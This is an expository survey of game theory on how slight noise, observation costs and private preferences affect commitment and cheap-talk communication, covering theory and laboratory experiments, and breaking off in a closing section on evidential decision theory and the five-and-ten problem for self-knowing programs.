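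*An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games with asymmetric players* (Heinemann 2024) tested games in which the global-game solution differs from the best reply to Laplacian beliefs. The best reply to Laplacian beliefs predicted individual choices better. The earlier success of global games in the laboratory may therefore be due more to subjects using a simple rule for dealing with uncertainty about others than to their following the long chain of eliminations from which theorists derive the threshold.

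## Commitments seen through noise or at a small cost, from 1995

In a global game, the players choose at the same time, but often one player can move first and profit from it. A firm that has already built a large factory may persuade a rival to build a small one. Heinrich von Stackelberg described this advantage in 1934 for two firms choosing how much to produce, and Thomas Schelling extended the idea to other kinds of conflict in 1960. Schelling pointed out that the first mover's commitment has to be irreversible and that news of it has to reach the other side reliably. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens if the news is slightly unreliable.

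In Bagwell's example, a leader and a follower each choose S or C, and the leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower: S | Follower: C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader: C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower does best by matching the leader. The leader gets 1 more from C than from S against any reply, but gets 2 more when the follower replies with S than with C. If both choose at once, the leader therefore plays C, the follower matches, and each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice before replying, the leader gets 5 by choosing S and 4 by choosing C, so the leader chooses S and the follower gets only 2.

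### A signal that is sometimes wrong

Now suppose the follower sees only a signal, *s* or *c*, which is wrong with probability ε. If the follower is certain that the leader plays S, a *c* must be an error, and the follower plays S after either signal. But then the leader does better by switching to C, which gives a payoff of 6. If the follower is certain that the leader plays C, the follower plays C after either signal, and the leader has no reason to switch. So (C, C) is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises, however small ε is. The leader's payoff drops from 5 to 4, and the follower's rises from 2 to 4.

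This jump comes from a tie between the follower's plans. If the signal is perfect and the leader plays S, the follower never sees *c*, so every plan for answering *c* gives the follower the same payoff. Backward reasoning selects the plan of answering *c* with C, which keeps the leader from choosing C. With noise, the follower sometimes sees *c* even though the leader has played S, so answering it with C lowers the follower's average payoff by ε. An exact maximiser drops the plan to avoid that loss.

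A follower who trusted the signal anyway would restore the leader's advantage. The leader would get 5 − 2ε from S and 4 + 2ε from C, so it would choose S whenever ε is below one quarter. These strategies form an ε-equilibrium, because the follower could gain only ε by changing plans.

The noise also makes a threat believable. The follower wants the leader to expect C whatever the leader does. With a perfect signal this is a bluff, because a follower who sees S does better by replying with S. Kim, in *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals*, explains that with slight noise the follower can carry out the threat, because a follower who is sure that the leader played C treats an *s* as an error and still plays C.

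A signal that can be wrong has a different effect from one that can only be missing. Suppose the follower sees the leader's choice correctly with probability 1 − ε and otherwise sees nothing. A follower who expects S and sees nothing plays S. The leader then gets 5 from S and 4 + 2ε from C, so choosing S is an equilibrium for any ε up to one half. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) analyses a similar game with different payoffs, in which the leader's commitment survives without randomisation if the follower sees it at least three quarters of the time. A leader who breaks the commitment will probably be seen, and the follower cannot dismiss what it sees as an error.

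### A leader who occasionally plays C

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. Bagwell had worked out the mixed equilibria of the example but gave them little weight. In one of them, the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε, and the follower always answers *s* with S but answers *c* with S only some of the time. With ε = 0.01, the calculation is as follows.

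- **The follower sees *c*.** Either the leader played S and the signal was wrong, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.01, or the leader played C and the signal was right, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.99. The two are equally likely, so S and C both give the follower 2.5 on average.
- **The follower sees *s*.** The leader almost certainly played S, so the follower does too.
- **The leader chooses.** If the follower answers *c* with S with probability *b*, the leader gets 3 + 2(0.99 + 0.01*b*) from S and 4 + 2(0.01 + 0.99*b*) from C. These are equal when *b* = 0.96/1.96, or about 49 percent, and both are then about 4.99.

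For any ε below one quarter, *b* is (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε). As ε goes to zero, the leader plays S with probability approaching 1 and earns a payoff approaching 5. Because the leader occasionally plays C, the follower has a reason to treat *c* as evidence of C.

A second mixed equilibrium is close to (C, C). With ε = 0.01, the leader plays S 1 percent of the time. The follower plays S about 51 percent of the time after seeing *s* and always plays C after seeing *c*. The leader gets about 4.01. The game therefore has three equilibria, and the effect of a little noise depends on which one the players are in.

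Turocy's *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (2016) computed the equilibria of Bagwell's game for different levels of accuracy. The equilibrium in which the leader usually plays S exists as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time. At exactly that accuracy, the leader plays S up to 75 percent of the time and gets 4.5. With any less accuracy, down to a coin flip, only (C, C) remains and the leader gets 4. For players in this equilibrium, the jump therefore occurs at a noise level of 25 percent instead of zero.

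Harsanyi's argument about small private tastes helps explain why a leader who is indifferent between S and C would play C exactly as often as the signal fails. Suppose leaders differ in how much they like C for its own sake, with tastes spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, and followers have similar tastes for S. With ε = 0.01, there is an equilibrium in which leaders with a taste above about 0.098 play C and the other 99 percent play S. A follower who sees *c* plays S if the follower's own taste for S is above about 0.012, which is true of 44 percent of followers. Nobody randomises, and the leaders still get about 4.99. Kim mentions a more general result of this kind, published by Giovanni Maggi in 1999, in which the leader's advantage returns if the leader has private information that doesn't affect the follower's payoff.

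Van Damme and Hurkens also combined ideas from Harsanyi and Selten with later work by Harsanyi into a theory for choosing among equilibria. The theory selects the equilibrium in which the leader usually plays S. This is weaker support than the existence of that equilibrium, because other principles could select a different one. (C, C) also withstands small changes in payoffs, because it is strict when the signal is noisy.

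*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the analysis to any number of leaders and followers. In games with generic payoffs, at least one outcome that backward reasoning allows under perfect observation stays close to an equilibrium outcome when the noise is small. If backward reasoning allows only one outcome, as in Bagwell's game, then some equilibrium of the noisy game has an outcome close to it. The result may fail in games with built-in payoff ties.

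### How sure the follower is of the leader

In Bagwell's argument, a follower who is certain that the leader chose S remains certain even after seeing a signal that S produces only one time in a hundred. Kim considers this too strong an assumption. In Kim's analogy, a reader who expects "memento" and sees "mementu" will assume a misspelling, but if the same reader sees "momentu", they may reasonably conclude that the writer meant "momentum".

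Kim proposes that players update their beliefs by the usual rules of probability only when the signal they see had more than some small threshold chance of appearing, given the choice they expected. After a less likely signal, they may believe anything. Suppose the threshold is 5 percent and the signal is wrong 1 percent of the time. A follower who expects S but sees *c* may then conclude that the leader played C, and reply with C. The leader gets 4.98 from S and 4.02 from C, so it keeps its commitment to S.

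The advantage of commitment survives only while the noise is below the threshold. If the noise stays at 1 percent and the threshold falls below that, Bagwell's result holds again, so the order in which the limits are taken matters. (C, C) also remains an equilibrium under Kim's rule. In games with more actions, the rule can support many outcomes between the one where the players choose simultaneously and the one where the follower sees everything.

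To defend the rule, Kim cites experiments by David Grether and by Charles Holt and Angela Smith, in which people departed from the laws of probability after very unlikely events. The experiments make the rule plausible as a description of people, but it is harder to accept as a standard for rational players, because the leader in Kim's equilibrium always plays S. Every *c* is therefore an error, and a follower who replies with C gets 1 instead of 2 each time.

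A follower who has some doubt about the leader doesn't need a special rule. Suppose the leader intends S but trembles and plays C with probability *d*. After seeing *c*, the follower compares the chance that the leader trembled with the chance that the signal is wrong. If *d* is 5 percent and ε is 1 percent, the probability that the leader played C is 84 percent, so the follower replies with C and the commitment holds. If ε is 10 percent, that probability is only 32 percent, and the follower ignores the signal. In Bagwell's game the follower trusts *c* exactly when *d* is larger than ε. If both shrink to zero, the result depends on which is larger as they shrink.

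Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's central argument is that commitment loses its value only if the follower is completely certain how the leader will behave. In practice, they argue, people are always a little unsure of another person's rationality, preferences or beliefs, so they would always pay something to see what that person did. This is a good reason not to apply Bagwell's result to every market in which firms observe each other imperfectly. But commitment keeps its value only if the follower's doubt is large enough to outweigh the noise.

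### Paying to look

In other games the follower can see the leader's choice exactly, but only by paying a fee. In *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, Vardy (2004) studied two-player games of this kind with finitely many actions. If the leader never randomises, the follower in equilibrium already knows what the leader will do, so the follower won't pay even a tiny fee to look. But if the follower doesn't look, the leader has no reason to keep to S, and the players end up at (C, C) again.

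A mixed equilibrium can preserve the leader's advantage here too. In Bagwell's table with a fee of 0.01, the leader plays S 99 percent of the time. The follower looks half the time and matches what it sees, and otherwise plays S without looking. Looking reveals a C 1 percent of the time and then raises the follower's payoff from 3 to 4, so the average gain is 0.01, which equals the fee. The leader gets 5 from playing S and also averages 5 from playing C, which yields 4 if the follower looks and 6 otherwise. The leader therefore keeps the full advantage of commitment, and the same construction works for any fee up to one half. As with noise, there are two other equilibria, (C, C) and one in which the leader plays S 1 percent of the time and gets 4.

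Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, however, found an important class of games in which the leader loses the whole benefit of commitment if the follower must pay to see the leader's move. In a *contest*, two players spend effort to win a prize, like lobbyists who want opposite decisions from a regulator. Suppose each player's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort, and the prize is worth 150 to the leader and 100 to the follower. If they choose at the same time, the leader spends 36 and the follower 24. The leader wins with a probability of 60 percent and gets 90 − 36 = 54 on average. If the follower sees the leader's effort for free, the leader spends 56.25, which discourages the follower from spending more than 18.75. The leader now wins 75 percent of the time and gets 56.25 on average. With any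 positive fee for looking, the leader's average falls back to 54.

The leader cannot prevent this by randomising, because randomising requires a tie between at least two levels of effort. In this contest the leader's payoff is strictly concave in effort (roughly, it rises to a single peak and then falls) whether or not the follower looks, so the average of the two payoffs also has a single peak. For example, if the follower looks half the time and otherwise spends 18.75, the leader's single best effort is about 40. The follower can work this out and stop paying to look, and then the leader has no reason to spend more than 36.

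The leader can adjust more finely in these contests than in Vardy's finite games. If efforts in the contest had to be whole numbers, a leader could at most be indifferent between two neighbouring levels, such as 56 and 57. Knowing which of the two the leader chose is worth less than 0.002 to the follower, who would therefore still never pay a fee of 0.01 to look. By Vardy's result, the follower would sometimes look if the fee were small enough. Whether commitment survives therefore depends on whether the fee or the step between efforts shrinks first.

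The leader's advantage from moving first also depends on what the follower can observe. In what Morgan and Várdy call a *tournament*, the follower can pay to see the result of the leader's effort, such as the distance of a long jump. Luck also affects the distance, so even a follower who is certain of the leader's effort learns something useful by looking. If the fee is small enough, the follower pays it and the leader keeps the whole advantage.

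In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse lets the follower in a contest pay for a more or less accurate signal, rather than choose only between perfect observation and none. If the leader would be more likely to win when both choose simultaneously, there is a mixed equilibrium in which the leader does better than with free and perfect observation. Pelosse interprets randomising as delegating the choice to a trustworthy third party. This interpretation seems to matter for the result, because Morgan and Várdy's leader fails because they cannot resist choosing the single best effort. A leader who can irrevocably delegate that choice already has a form of commitment.

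Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, extended the negative result to standard models in which firms choose quantities or prices. They also found that the value of commitment returns if players make the kind of errors assumed in quantal response equilibrium, where players choose better actions more often but not always. In Bagwell's table, for example, if the leader plays C by mistake 5 percent of the time, looking is worth 0.05 to a follower who would otherwise play S. That exceeds a fee of 0.01, so the follower strictly prefers to pay it, and no player has to be indifferent.

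### Leaders and followers in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's result with economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin. They kept the structure of Bagwell's game but changed the payoffs, given here in German marks.

| | Follower: S | Follower: C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader: C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

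The mixed equilibria have the same formulas as in Bagwell's game. Forty students took part in each of three sessions, half of them as leaders. They played five rounds, never meeting the same opponent twice, and learned the outcome after each round. In one session the follower saw the leader's choice directly. In the other two, the leader put the choice in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the right or the wrong signal on the outside. The signal was wrong for one chip in one session and for ten in the other. Followers replied before opening the envelope. Another 22 students later played ten rounds with a signal that was wrong 10 percent of the time.

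The table shows how many leaders chose S.

| Round | No noise (of 20) | 1% wrong (of 20) | 10% wrong (of 20) | 10% wrong, long session (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 | 7 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 | 9 |
| 6 | | | | 8 |
| 7 | | | | 8 |
| 8 | | | | 9 |
| 9 | | | | 9 |
| 10 | | | | 9 |

Leaders in the noisy sessions learned to choose S, although they should have learned to choose C if noise destroyed commitment. With 1 percent noise, both players chose S in 74 percent of all pairs and C in 13 percent. Without noise, the figures were 69 and 22 percent. Huck and Müller suspect that students in the session without noise got bored and switched to C for variety, since only three of their 23 choices of C followed a bad experience with S.

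Noise of 10 percent did make a difference in the first round, when 13 of 20 leaders chose C, compared with 5 of 20 without noise. But even then, six of the seven followers who saw *s* answered with S, so the leaders who chose C were more cautious than they needed to be. Over all the noisy sessions, followers answered *s* with C only 16 times, or about 8 percent of the time, whereas in Bagwell's equilibrium they would always do so.

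Huck and Müller conclude that experienced players may have reached the equilibrium of van Damme and Hurkens. In the last rounds, the share of leaders choosing S did not differ significantly from 1 − ε. But with 20 leaders in one session and 11 in the other, such a test can detect only large differences. The followers' answers to *c* would be more revealing, but Huck and Müller acknowledge that they had few of them. The last rounds of the 1 percent session and the long session produced only five *c* signals in total.

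Their counts for all rounds better fit a simpler explanation: followers trusted *c* because it was usually correct. In the mixed equilibrium, followers would answer *c* with S about 49 percent of the time with 1 percent noise and 37.5 percent of the time with 10 percent noise, but they did so in only 4 of 18 cases and 10 of 84. A *c* would also be as likely to be false as true in that equilibrium, but about nine in ten *c* signals across the noisy sessions were correct, because many leaders were still choosing C. Leaders who noticed that followers trusted the signal had good reason to choose S.

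Some of this doubt about leaders remained among experienced players. In each of the last three rounds of the long session, the same two of the 11 leaders chose C. They later said that C seemed less risky because it avoided the lowest payoff, 1.60. With 18 percent of leaders choosing C and 10 percent of signals wrong, a follower who sees *c* should believe it. If followers trust every signal, a leader gets 4.48 on average from S and 3.52 from C. The experiment is strong evidence that a little noise doesn't destroy commitment among ordinary people. It doesn't test how followers act when they are certain of the leader's choice, as Bagwell's are, because the followers in the experiment had no reason to be certain.

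Morgan and Várdy (2004) studied the costly version in the laboratory in *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*. This version allows a cleaner comparison because an experimenter can record whether followers look. In the mixed equilibrium of Bagwell's game, half of the followers look whenever the fee is below one half, and only the leader's behaviour changes with the fee. If followers look because they are unsure of the leader, fewer should look as the fee rises.

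Followers would gain from being unable to see the leader's move at all. In Bagwell's table, the follower gets 4 if the leader knows that the follower cannot see, and 2 if the follower sees everything. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested whether people use this advantage in a bargaining game where one player can commit to not seeing the other's demand. Subjects learned to make this commitment, but only after a substantial time.

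## Messages the sender has no reason to choose between, 2007 to 2026

In Bagwell's game, the leader's move affects both players' payoffs even if the follower never sees it. In contrast, a seller's advice to "buy A" or "buy B" affects payoffs only if the buyer acts on it. Economists call such messages *cheap talk* when they are free to send and the listener cannot verify them.

Every cheap-talk game has an *uninformative equilibrium*, often called babbling. The listener ignores all messages, so the speaker has no reason to make them depend on the facts. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that an informative equilibrium can also exist if the two sides' interests are close enough. But suppose the speaker wants the same thing whatever the facts are, such as the largest possible order from the listener. If two messages led to different orders, the speaker would always send the one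 that led to the larger. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), for example, every type of sender wants the other side to cooperate, so free messages carry no information. The argument fails only if the speaker is exactly indifferent between the listener's responses.

### Honest advice from an indifferent seller

A seller earns the same amount on products A and B. Only one is right for the buyer. Each is equally likely to be the right one, and only the seller knows which it is. The buyer gets 1 from the right product and 0 from the wrong one. If the seller always recommends the right product, the buyer does best by following the advice. The seller gains nothing by lying, so honest advice is an equilibrium.

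Here the tie comes from equal earnings. In 2010 Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh showed that the two sides can also create a tie through what the messages mean, if there are at least two separate things to learn. Suppose an expert knows the quality of two projects, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a ministry gives each project funding equal to its expected quality. The expert wants as much total funding as possible, so the ministry would not believe "both are excellent". But the expert can credibly say which project is better, because the ministry then gives that project 2/3 and the other 1/3, and the total is 1 whichever project the expert names.

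If the expert is known to care 10 percent more about the second project, this comparison no longer creates a tie, but a different comparison does. All possible pairs of qualities form a square, and the message tells the ministry which side of a dividing line the true pair is on. Rotating the line 180 degrees swaps the meanings of the two messages, which reverses the expert's preference between them. At some angle in between, the expert must be indifferent. Levy and Razin were less optimistic about such constructions, and proved in *Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that informative equilibria rest on knife-edge assumptions when the conflict of interest is large.

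Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid generalised the idea in 2020 to any sender whose preferences are public and do not depend on the facts. Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2023), in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives*, use their leading example, retold here as a story about a consultant. A client has problem 1 or problem 2, with equal probability, and can buy nothing, a small project or a big one. The consultant earns 0, 1 or 2 respectively. The client's payoffs are:

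| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Small project | 4 | 0 |
| Big project | 0 | 4 |

Without advice, either project is worth 2 on average, so the client buys nothing and the consultant earns 0. Fully honest advice cannot work, because the consultant would always recommend the big project. But suppose the consultant recommends the big project every time for problem 2 and one third of the time for problem 1. After that recommendation, the client thinks the probability of problem 2 is 3/4. The big project is then worth 3, the same as buying nothing, and the client buys it half the time. The consultant earns 1 on average from either recommendation, so has no reason to favor one. The client's average payoff rises from 3 to 3.33.

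### A taste the buyer cannot see

Now suppose the seller of A and B has a slight private taste *t* for recommending A, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. A seller with a positive *t* recommends A whatever the facts, and one with a negative *t* recommends B. The advice no longer depends on which product is right, so the buyer's expected payoff falls from 1 to 0.5, however small ε is.

Small private tastes leave sellers recommending A half the time, but the recommendation no longer depends on the facts. Harsanyi's purification theorem, which shows that such tastes barely disturb most mixed equilibria, does not rule this out. Barton (2022) explains why in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*. An honest seller gets the same payoff as one who recommends A or B by tossing a coin. More generally, a sender who doesn't care about the facts can replace any plan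 that depends on them with a random choice among plans that don't, and do equally well. No behaviour by the buyer can therefore make honesty strictly better. In matching pennies, by contrast, a slight shift in the opponent's behaviour gives each type of player a strict reason to choose its equilibrium action.

Christoph Diehl and Christoph Kuzmics proved in 2021 that slight uncertainty about the sender's preferences eliminates every informative equilibrium in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model. If the expert's relative concern for the second project is private, the ministry can choose a dividing line that makes an expert with a weight of exactly 1.1 indifferent between the messages, but an expert with a weight of 1.1001 will prefer one message and send it whatever the facts. When weights vary continuously, a weight of exactly 1.1 has probability zero. If the ministry instead thought one particular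 weight was likely enough, it could draw the line for that expert and still learn something.

### Barton's theorem

Barton extended this result in 2026 beyond ordinary cheap talk, to messages that pass through a mediator and to receivers who can commit in advance to a response. In the general model, an agent observes a fact that does not affect its payoff, then chooses an action. A designer, who cannot see the fact, has fixed the consequences of each action. If the agent's preferences are public, the designer can choose consequences that make every reasonable action equally good for the agent, who is then willing to follow any plan, including one that reveals the fact.

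For example, a customer could promise a contractor work whose profit exactly offsets the effort the contractor has spent on persuasion. The contractor then nets zero whatever it recommends, so it is willing to recommend the best service. But the customer cannot make it do so, even when preferences are public, because the contractor would do equally well by giving the same recommendation every time.

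Barton's condition on private preferences, *prevalence*, requires the agent's payoffs to have a joint probability density when there are finitely many possible outcomes. Roughly, the designer's uncertainty must spread in every direction, so that no exact relation between payoffs, such as a tie, has positive probability. When outcomes vary continuously along several dimensions, it is enough for the agent's weights on those dimensions to have a density. Under prevalence, almost every type of agent behaves the same way whatever the fact is.

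The proof uses the highest expected payoff an agent can reach, as a function of the agent's preferences. This function is convex because it is the maximum of linear functions, one for each outcome. For the seller with taste *t*, it is max(*t*, 0) plus a constant, with slope 1 where the seller recommends A and 0 where the seller recommends B. The function has a kink wherever two different outcomes tie, as at *t* = 0. But a convex function of finitely many variables is differentiable almost everywhere, so a preference drawn from a density has zero probability of landing on a kink. Almost every agent therefore has a single best outcome, which is the same for every fact because the fact does not enter the agent's payoff.

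The seller's taste may concern only part of the outcome. If it concerns only the recommendation, as above, the buyer learns nothing from the recommendation. If it concerns only which product the buyer ends up with, the seller may tell the truth, but only to a buyer whose purchase does not depend on what the seller says.

### Punishing what only one player has seen

The same theorem limits cooperation in repeated games where each player gets a private, noisy reading of what the others did. Barton's example is a group of people who each contribute between 0 and 1 to a public good every round. Suppose there are two players, each contributed unit is worth 0.8 to each player, and the next round's payoffs count 0.9 times as much as this round's. A player who contributes a unit loses 0.2 in that round, so nobody contributes if the game has only one round.

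The players can sustain contributions if each cuts their next contribution by 0.278 for every unit the other seems to have withheld. Withholding a unit then saves a player 0.2 now and loses them 0.278 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.2 in the next round. Each player is therefore always indifferent between contributing and withholding, and so is willing to punish whatever the other has seen. Economists call such an equilibrium *belief-free*.

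But if a shortage of cash makes a contribution worth only 0.79 to one player this round, that player contributes nothing, while a player who values it at 0.81 contributes everything. Neither reacts to the reading, so nobody punishes and nobody has a reason to contribute. Barton proves that, with prevalent private preferences, belief-free equilibria can only repeat equilibria of the one-round game. If players also see a noisy public signal, it is the only signal they can use in equilibria where actions depend on neither private tastes nor randomisation.

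Cooperation can still survive if players sometimes withhold contributions because of their private circumstances. A bad reading is then evidence that the other player really withheld and may do so again, which gives the player who sees it a reason to respond. A leader who occasionally plays C has the same effect in Bagwell's game. Barton argues informally that noisier readings require more frequent withholding and milder punishments, but does not derive a full equilibrium with both private tastes and noisy readings.

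Small changes in how players form beliefs can also undo cooperation that depends on players being indifferent. In Spiegler (2025), *Machine-Learning to Trust*, players move one after another, and each gains 1 if the next player cooperates. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.3, players can always cooperate after cooperation and do so 70 percent of the time after defection, which makes each exactly indifferent. Spiegler then has players learn from past behaviour by a method that penalises complicated beliefs. If this loss is always the same size and everyone cooperates, there are no defections to learn from, so distinguishing what follows defection from what follows cooperation doesn't make predictions more accurate. Any penalty, however small, then makes the method drop the distinction, and the players lose their reason to cooperate.

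### How strong the concern for honesty must be

One can defend the honest seller by treating the equilibrium as approximate. A seller whose taste is at most ε gives up at most ε by being honest, so honest advice is still an ε-equilibrium. Barton accepts this reading because a model may leave out some minor factor that makes people choose honestly. But random advice that the buyer ignores is also an ε-equilibrium, so to predict honesty, one has to say what the missing factor is. Barton identifies two possibilities. The facts may slightly affect the sender's payoff or what the sender expects the receiver to do.

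Suppose the seller gets a small extra payoff κ when the buyer ends up with the right product. If A is right and the buyer follows the advice, recommending A gives the seller *t* + κ more than recommending B. If B is right, recommending B gives κ − *t* more. So the seller is honest whenever *t* lies between −κ and κ.

- **If κ is larger than ε**, honesty is strictly best for every seller, and the buyer gets 1.
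- **If κ is smaller than ε**, a share κ/ε of sellers is honest and the rest always recommend their favourite. The buyer's expected payoff is ½ + κ/(2ε).

With κ = 0.002 and ε = 0.01, one seller in five is honest and the buyer gets 0.6. Dividing both numbers by a thousand would not change this result, because the outcome depends only on their ratio. As κ goes to zero with ε fixed, the buyer's payoff falls to 0.5, but as ε goes to zero with κ fixed, it rises to 1. Saying that people care a little about the truth is therefore not enough to defend honest advice. They have to care about it more than about whatever else might tip the choice. Even then, the uninformative equilibrium remains, because the seller cannot help a buyer who ignores all advice.

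*Robust Communication* (Barton, 2022) gives examples of such concerns, including a salesperson's slight sympathy for the buyer and a broker's slight dislike of lying. Whether they help depends on the equilibrium. Instead of private tastes, Steg and colleagues study which equilibria survive when a publicly known preference depends slightly on the facts. Suppose the consultant earns a small extra amount κ when the client buys the right project. For problem 1, the consultant is still indifferent between the recommendations if the client, after hearing the big project recommended, buys it with probability (1 + κ)/2, slightly more than half. For problem 2, the consultant now strictly prefers to recommend the big project, so the equilibrium survives. If κ is slightly negative, the consultant would rather recommend the small project for problem 2, and the equilibrium fails.

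The consultant's game has other equilibria, with average earnings between 0 and 1, in which the consultant makes both recommendations for both problems. The consultant must then be indifferent between the recommendations for each problem, and the client's behaviour can make this true for both only if κ is exactly zero. Steg and colleagues prove that no informative equilibrium payoff survives every small dependence on the facts. But with two states, the sender's highest equilibrium payoff always survives a range of such dependences.

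Barton's earlier paper covers any finite number of states and also requires the equilibrium to survive small private differences. For each equilibrium, it draws a line from each state to every message the sender uses in that state. Under weak conditions, the equilibrium survives some range of small state-dependent preferences if and only if the lines form no loop. The consultant's best equilibrium has three lines and no loop, while the intermediate ones have four lines that form a loop.

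Sympathy can even prevent communication. Barton describes a salesperson offering products of increasing quality. Persuasion works only if the buyer risks an expensive mistake. A sympathetic salesperson won't cause that mistake, so only the uninformative equilibrium survives, although both sides would prefer the persuasive one. If the sender is instead averse to lying, only simple equilibria survive, in which the sender lies in just one state or only one message is ever a lie.

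The second possibility is that the receiver knows something too. If the buyer has a 0.1 percent chance of recognising a wrong recommendation and then shops elsewhere, a seller who earns 10 on a sale expects to lose 0.01 by lying, which works like a κ of 0.01. But *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2023) shows that even a tiny amount of private information held by the receiver can lower the sender's highest payoff in some games, though it leaves it unchanged in others.

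Tiny costs of sending messages can also make talk informative. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, messages that are uninformative when free become partly informative when their cost differs slightly, in the right direction, between types of sender. Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, finds a larger jump. In one example, an analyst finds it costly to report a number that differs from the output of a private valuation model. At zero cost this is ordinary cheap talk, and the client learns only roughly what the analyst knows. But as a positive cost shrinks towards zero, there is an equilibrium in which the client comes to learn almost everything. Analysts exaggerate more when the cost per unit of exaggeration is lower, which spreads their reports so widely that differences between their private models hardly matter. Because of this extra exaggeration, the analyst's total cost does not vanish.

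### When noise in the channel helps

Noise can also improve communication when the sender already cares about the facts. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) starts from Crawford and Sobel's standard example. The sender knows a number θ, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to θ, the sender wants the action to be θ + *b*, and each loses the square of the distance between the action and their ideal.

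With *b* = 0.1, the most informative equilibrium without noise has only two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The receiver responds with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. A sender with θ = 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so this sender is indifferent between the messages. Every other sender strictly prefers the true message. The receiver's average loss is 0.0308. A third message is impossible because each interval has to be 0.4 wider than the one below it, and three such intervals do not fit between 0 and 1.

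If the channel has a 1/126 chance (about 0.8 percent) of replacing the sender's message with a random one, an equilibrium with three groups becomes possible.

- **θ below 0.04.** The sender picks a message at random from almost all those available. The receiver suspects an error and chooses 0.10.
- **θ between 0.04 and 0.32.** The sender uses one particular message, and the receiver chooses 0.18.
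- **θ above 0.32.** The sender uses another particular message, and the receiver chooses 0.66.

If the receiver knew that θ was below 0.04, the best action would be 0.02. Senders in this group want an action between 0.10 and 0.14, so they would rather imitate the middle group and get 0.18. The possibility of an error raises the receiver's response to 0.10, which makes these senders willing to identify themselves. Random errors are spread over a continuum of messages, so they almost never produce either of the two special messages, and the receiver can trust those two completely.

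The finer division would reduce the receiver's loss to 0.0280 if no messages were lost. Lost messages raise it to 0.0285, and the receiver's inability to tell which messages are errors raises it to 0.0300, still below the original 0.0308. The sender gains by the same amount. Blume and colleagues prove that small enough noise allows such an improvement for every *b* below one half, apart from isolated values such as 1/8 and 1/18. For *b* between one quarter and one half, no information gets through without noise.

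Blume and colleagues trace the idea to a 1991 example of Myerson's in which a carrier pigeon, when released, arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in only one of two states. If it arrives, the receiver knows the state, but if it doesn't, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. The receiver therefore reacts less strongly when no pigeon arrives, enough for the sender to communicate, which would be impossible with a reliable messenger.

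The benefit of noise in Blume and colleagues' example fades smoothly as errors become rarer. The lowest group shrinks to nothing, and the receiver's loss returns to 0.0308. Almost all senders strictly prefer one message to the other, so a small change in the receiver's responses only moves the boundaries between groups. Errors in the channel would also do little harm to the indifferent seller's advice. If the channel reversed 1 percent of recommendations, the seller would still be exactly indifferent, and the buyer would get 0.99.

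## Decision makers and programs that rule an action out

In the games so far, noise mattered because other players responded to it. It can also matter to a single decision maker who is certain not to take some action.

*Evidential decision theory* tells an agent to take the action with the highest expected payoff, given that the agent takes it. For an action *a*, this conditional expectation is

(sum over outcomes of payoff × probability that *a* and the outcome both occur) / (probability of *a*).

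If the agent is certain not to take *a*, both parts are zero, so their ratio is undefined. A clerk who is certain to refuse every application therefore can't use the theory to compare refusing with granting, although that comparison was supposed to be the reason for refusing. This problem most affects agents that know themselves well. A program that knows its own code and its surroundings may be able to work out what it will do, and every other action then has probability zero.

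### The five-and-ten problem

Agents that reason by logical proof have a similar difficulty. Suppose a program can take a $5 note or a $10 note and keeps whichever it takes. It knows its own code, and it looks for a proof of this statement:

"If I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0."

Suppose a program must choose between $5 and $10. It looks for a proof that if it takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing. If it finds a proof, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If the program takes the $5, the second half of the statement is true even though it looks false, because in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Any other claim about what follows from taking the $10 would also be true, so the rule is less harmless than it seems.

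A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true, since a program that found one would take the 5, get 5 and leave the 10. The program can establish this by examining its own code. As LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues explain in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, implies that if a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. So a proof exists, and a program that searches long enough finds it and takes the 5. Every step is valid, but the claim about the 10 is true only because the program doesn't take the 10.

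### Taking every action some of the time

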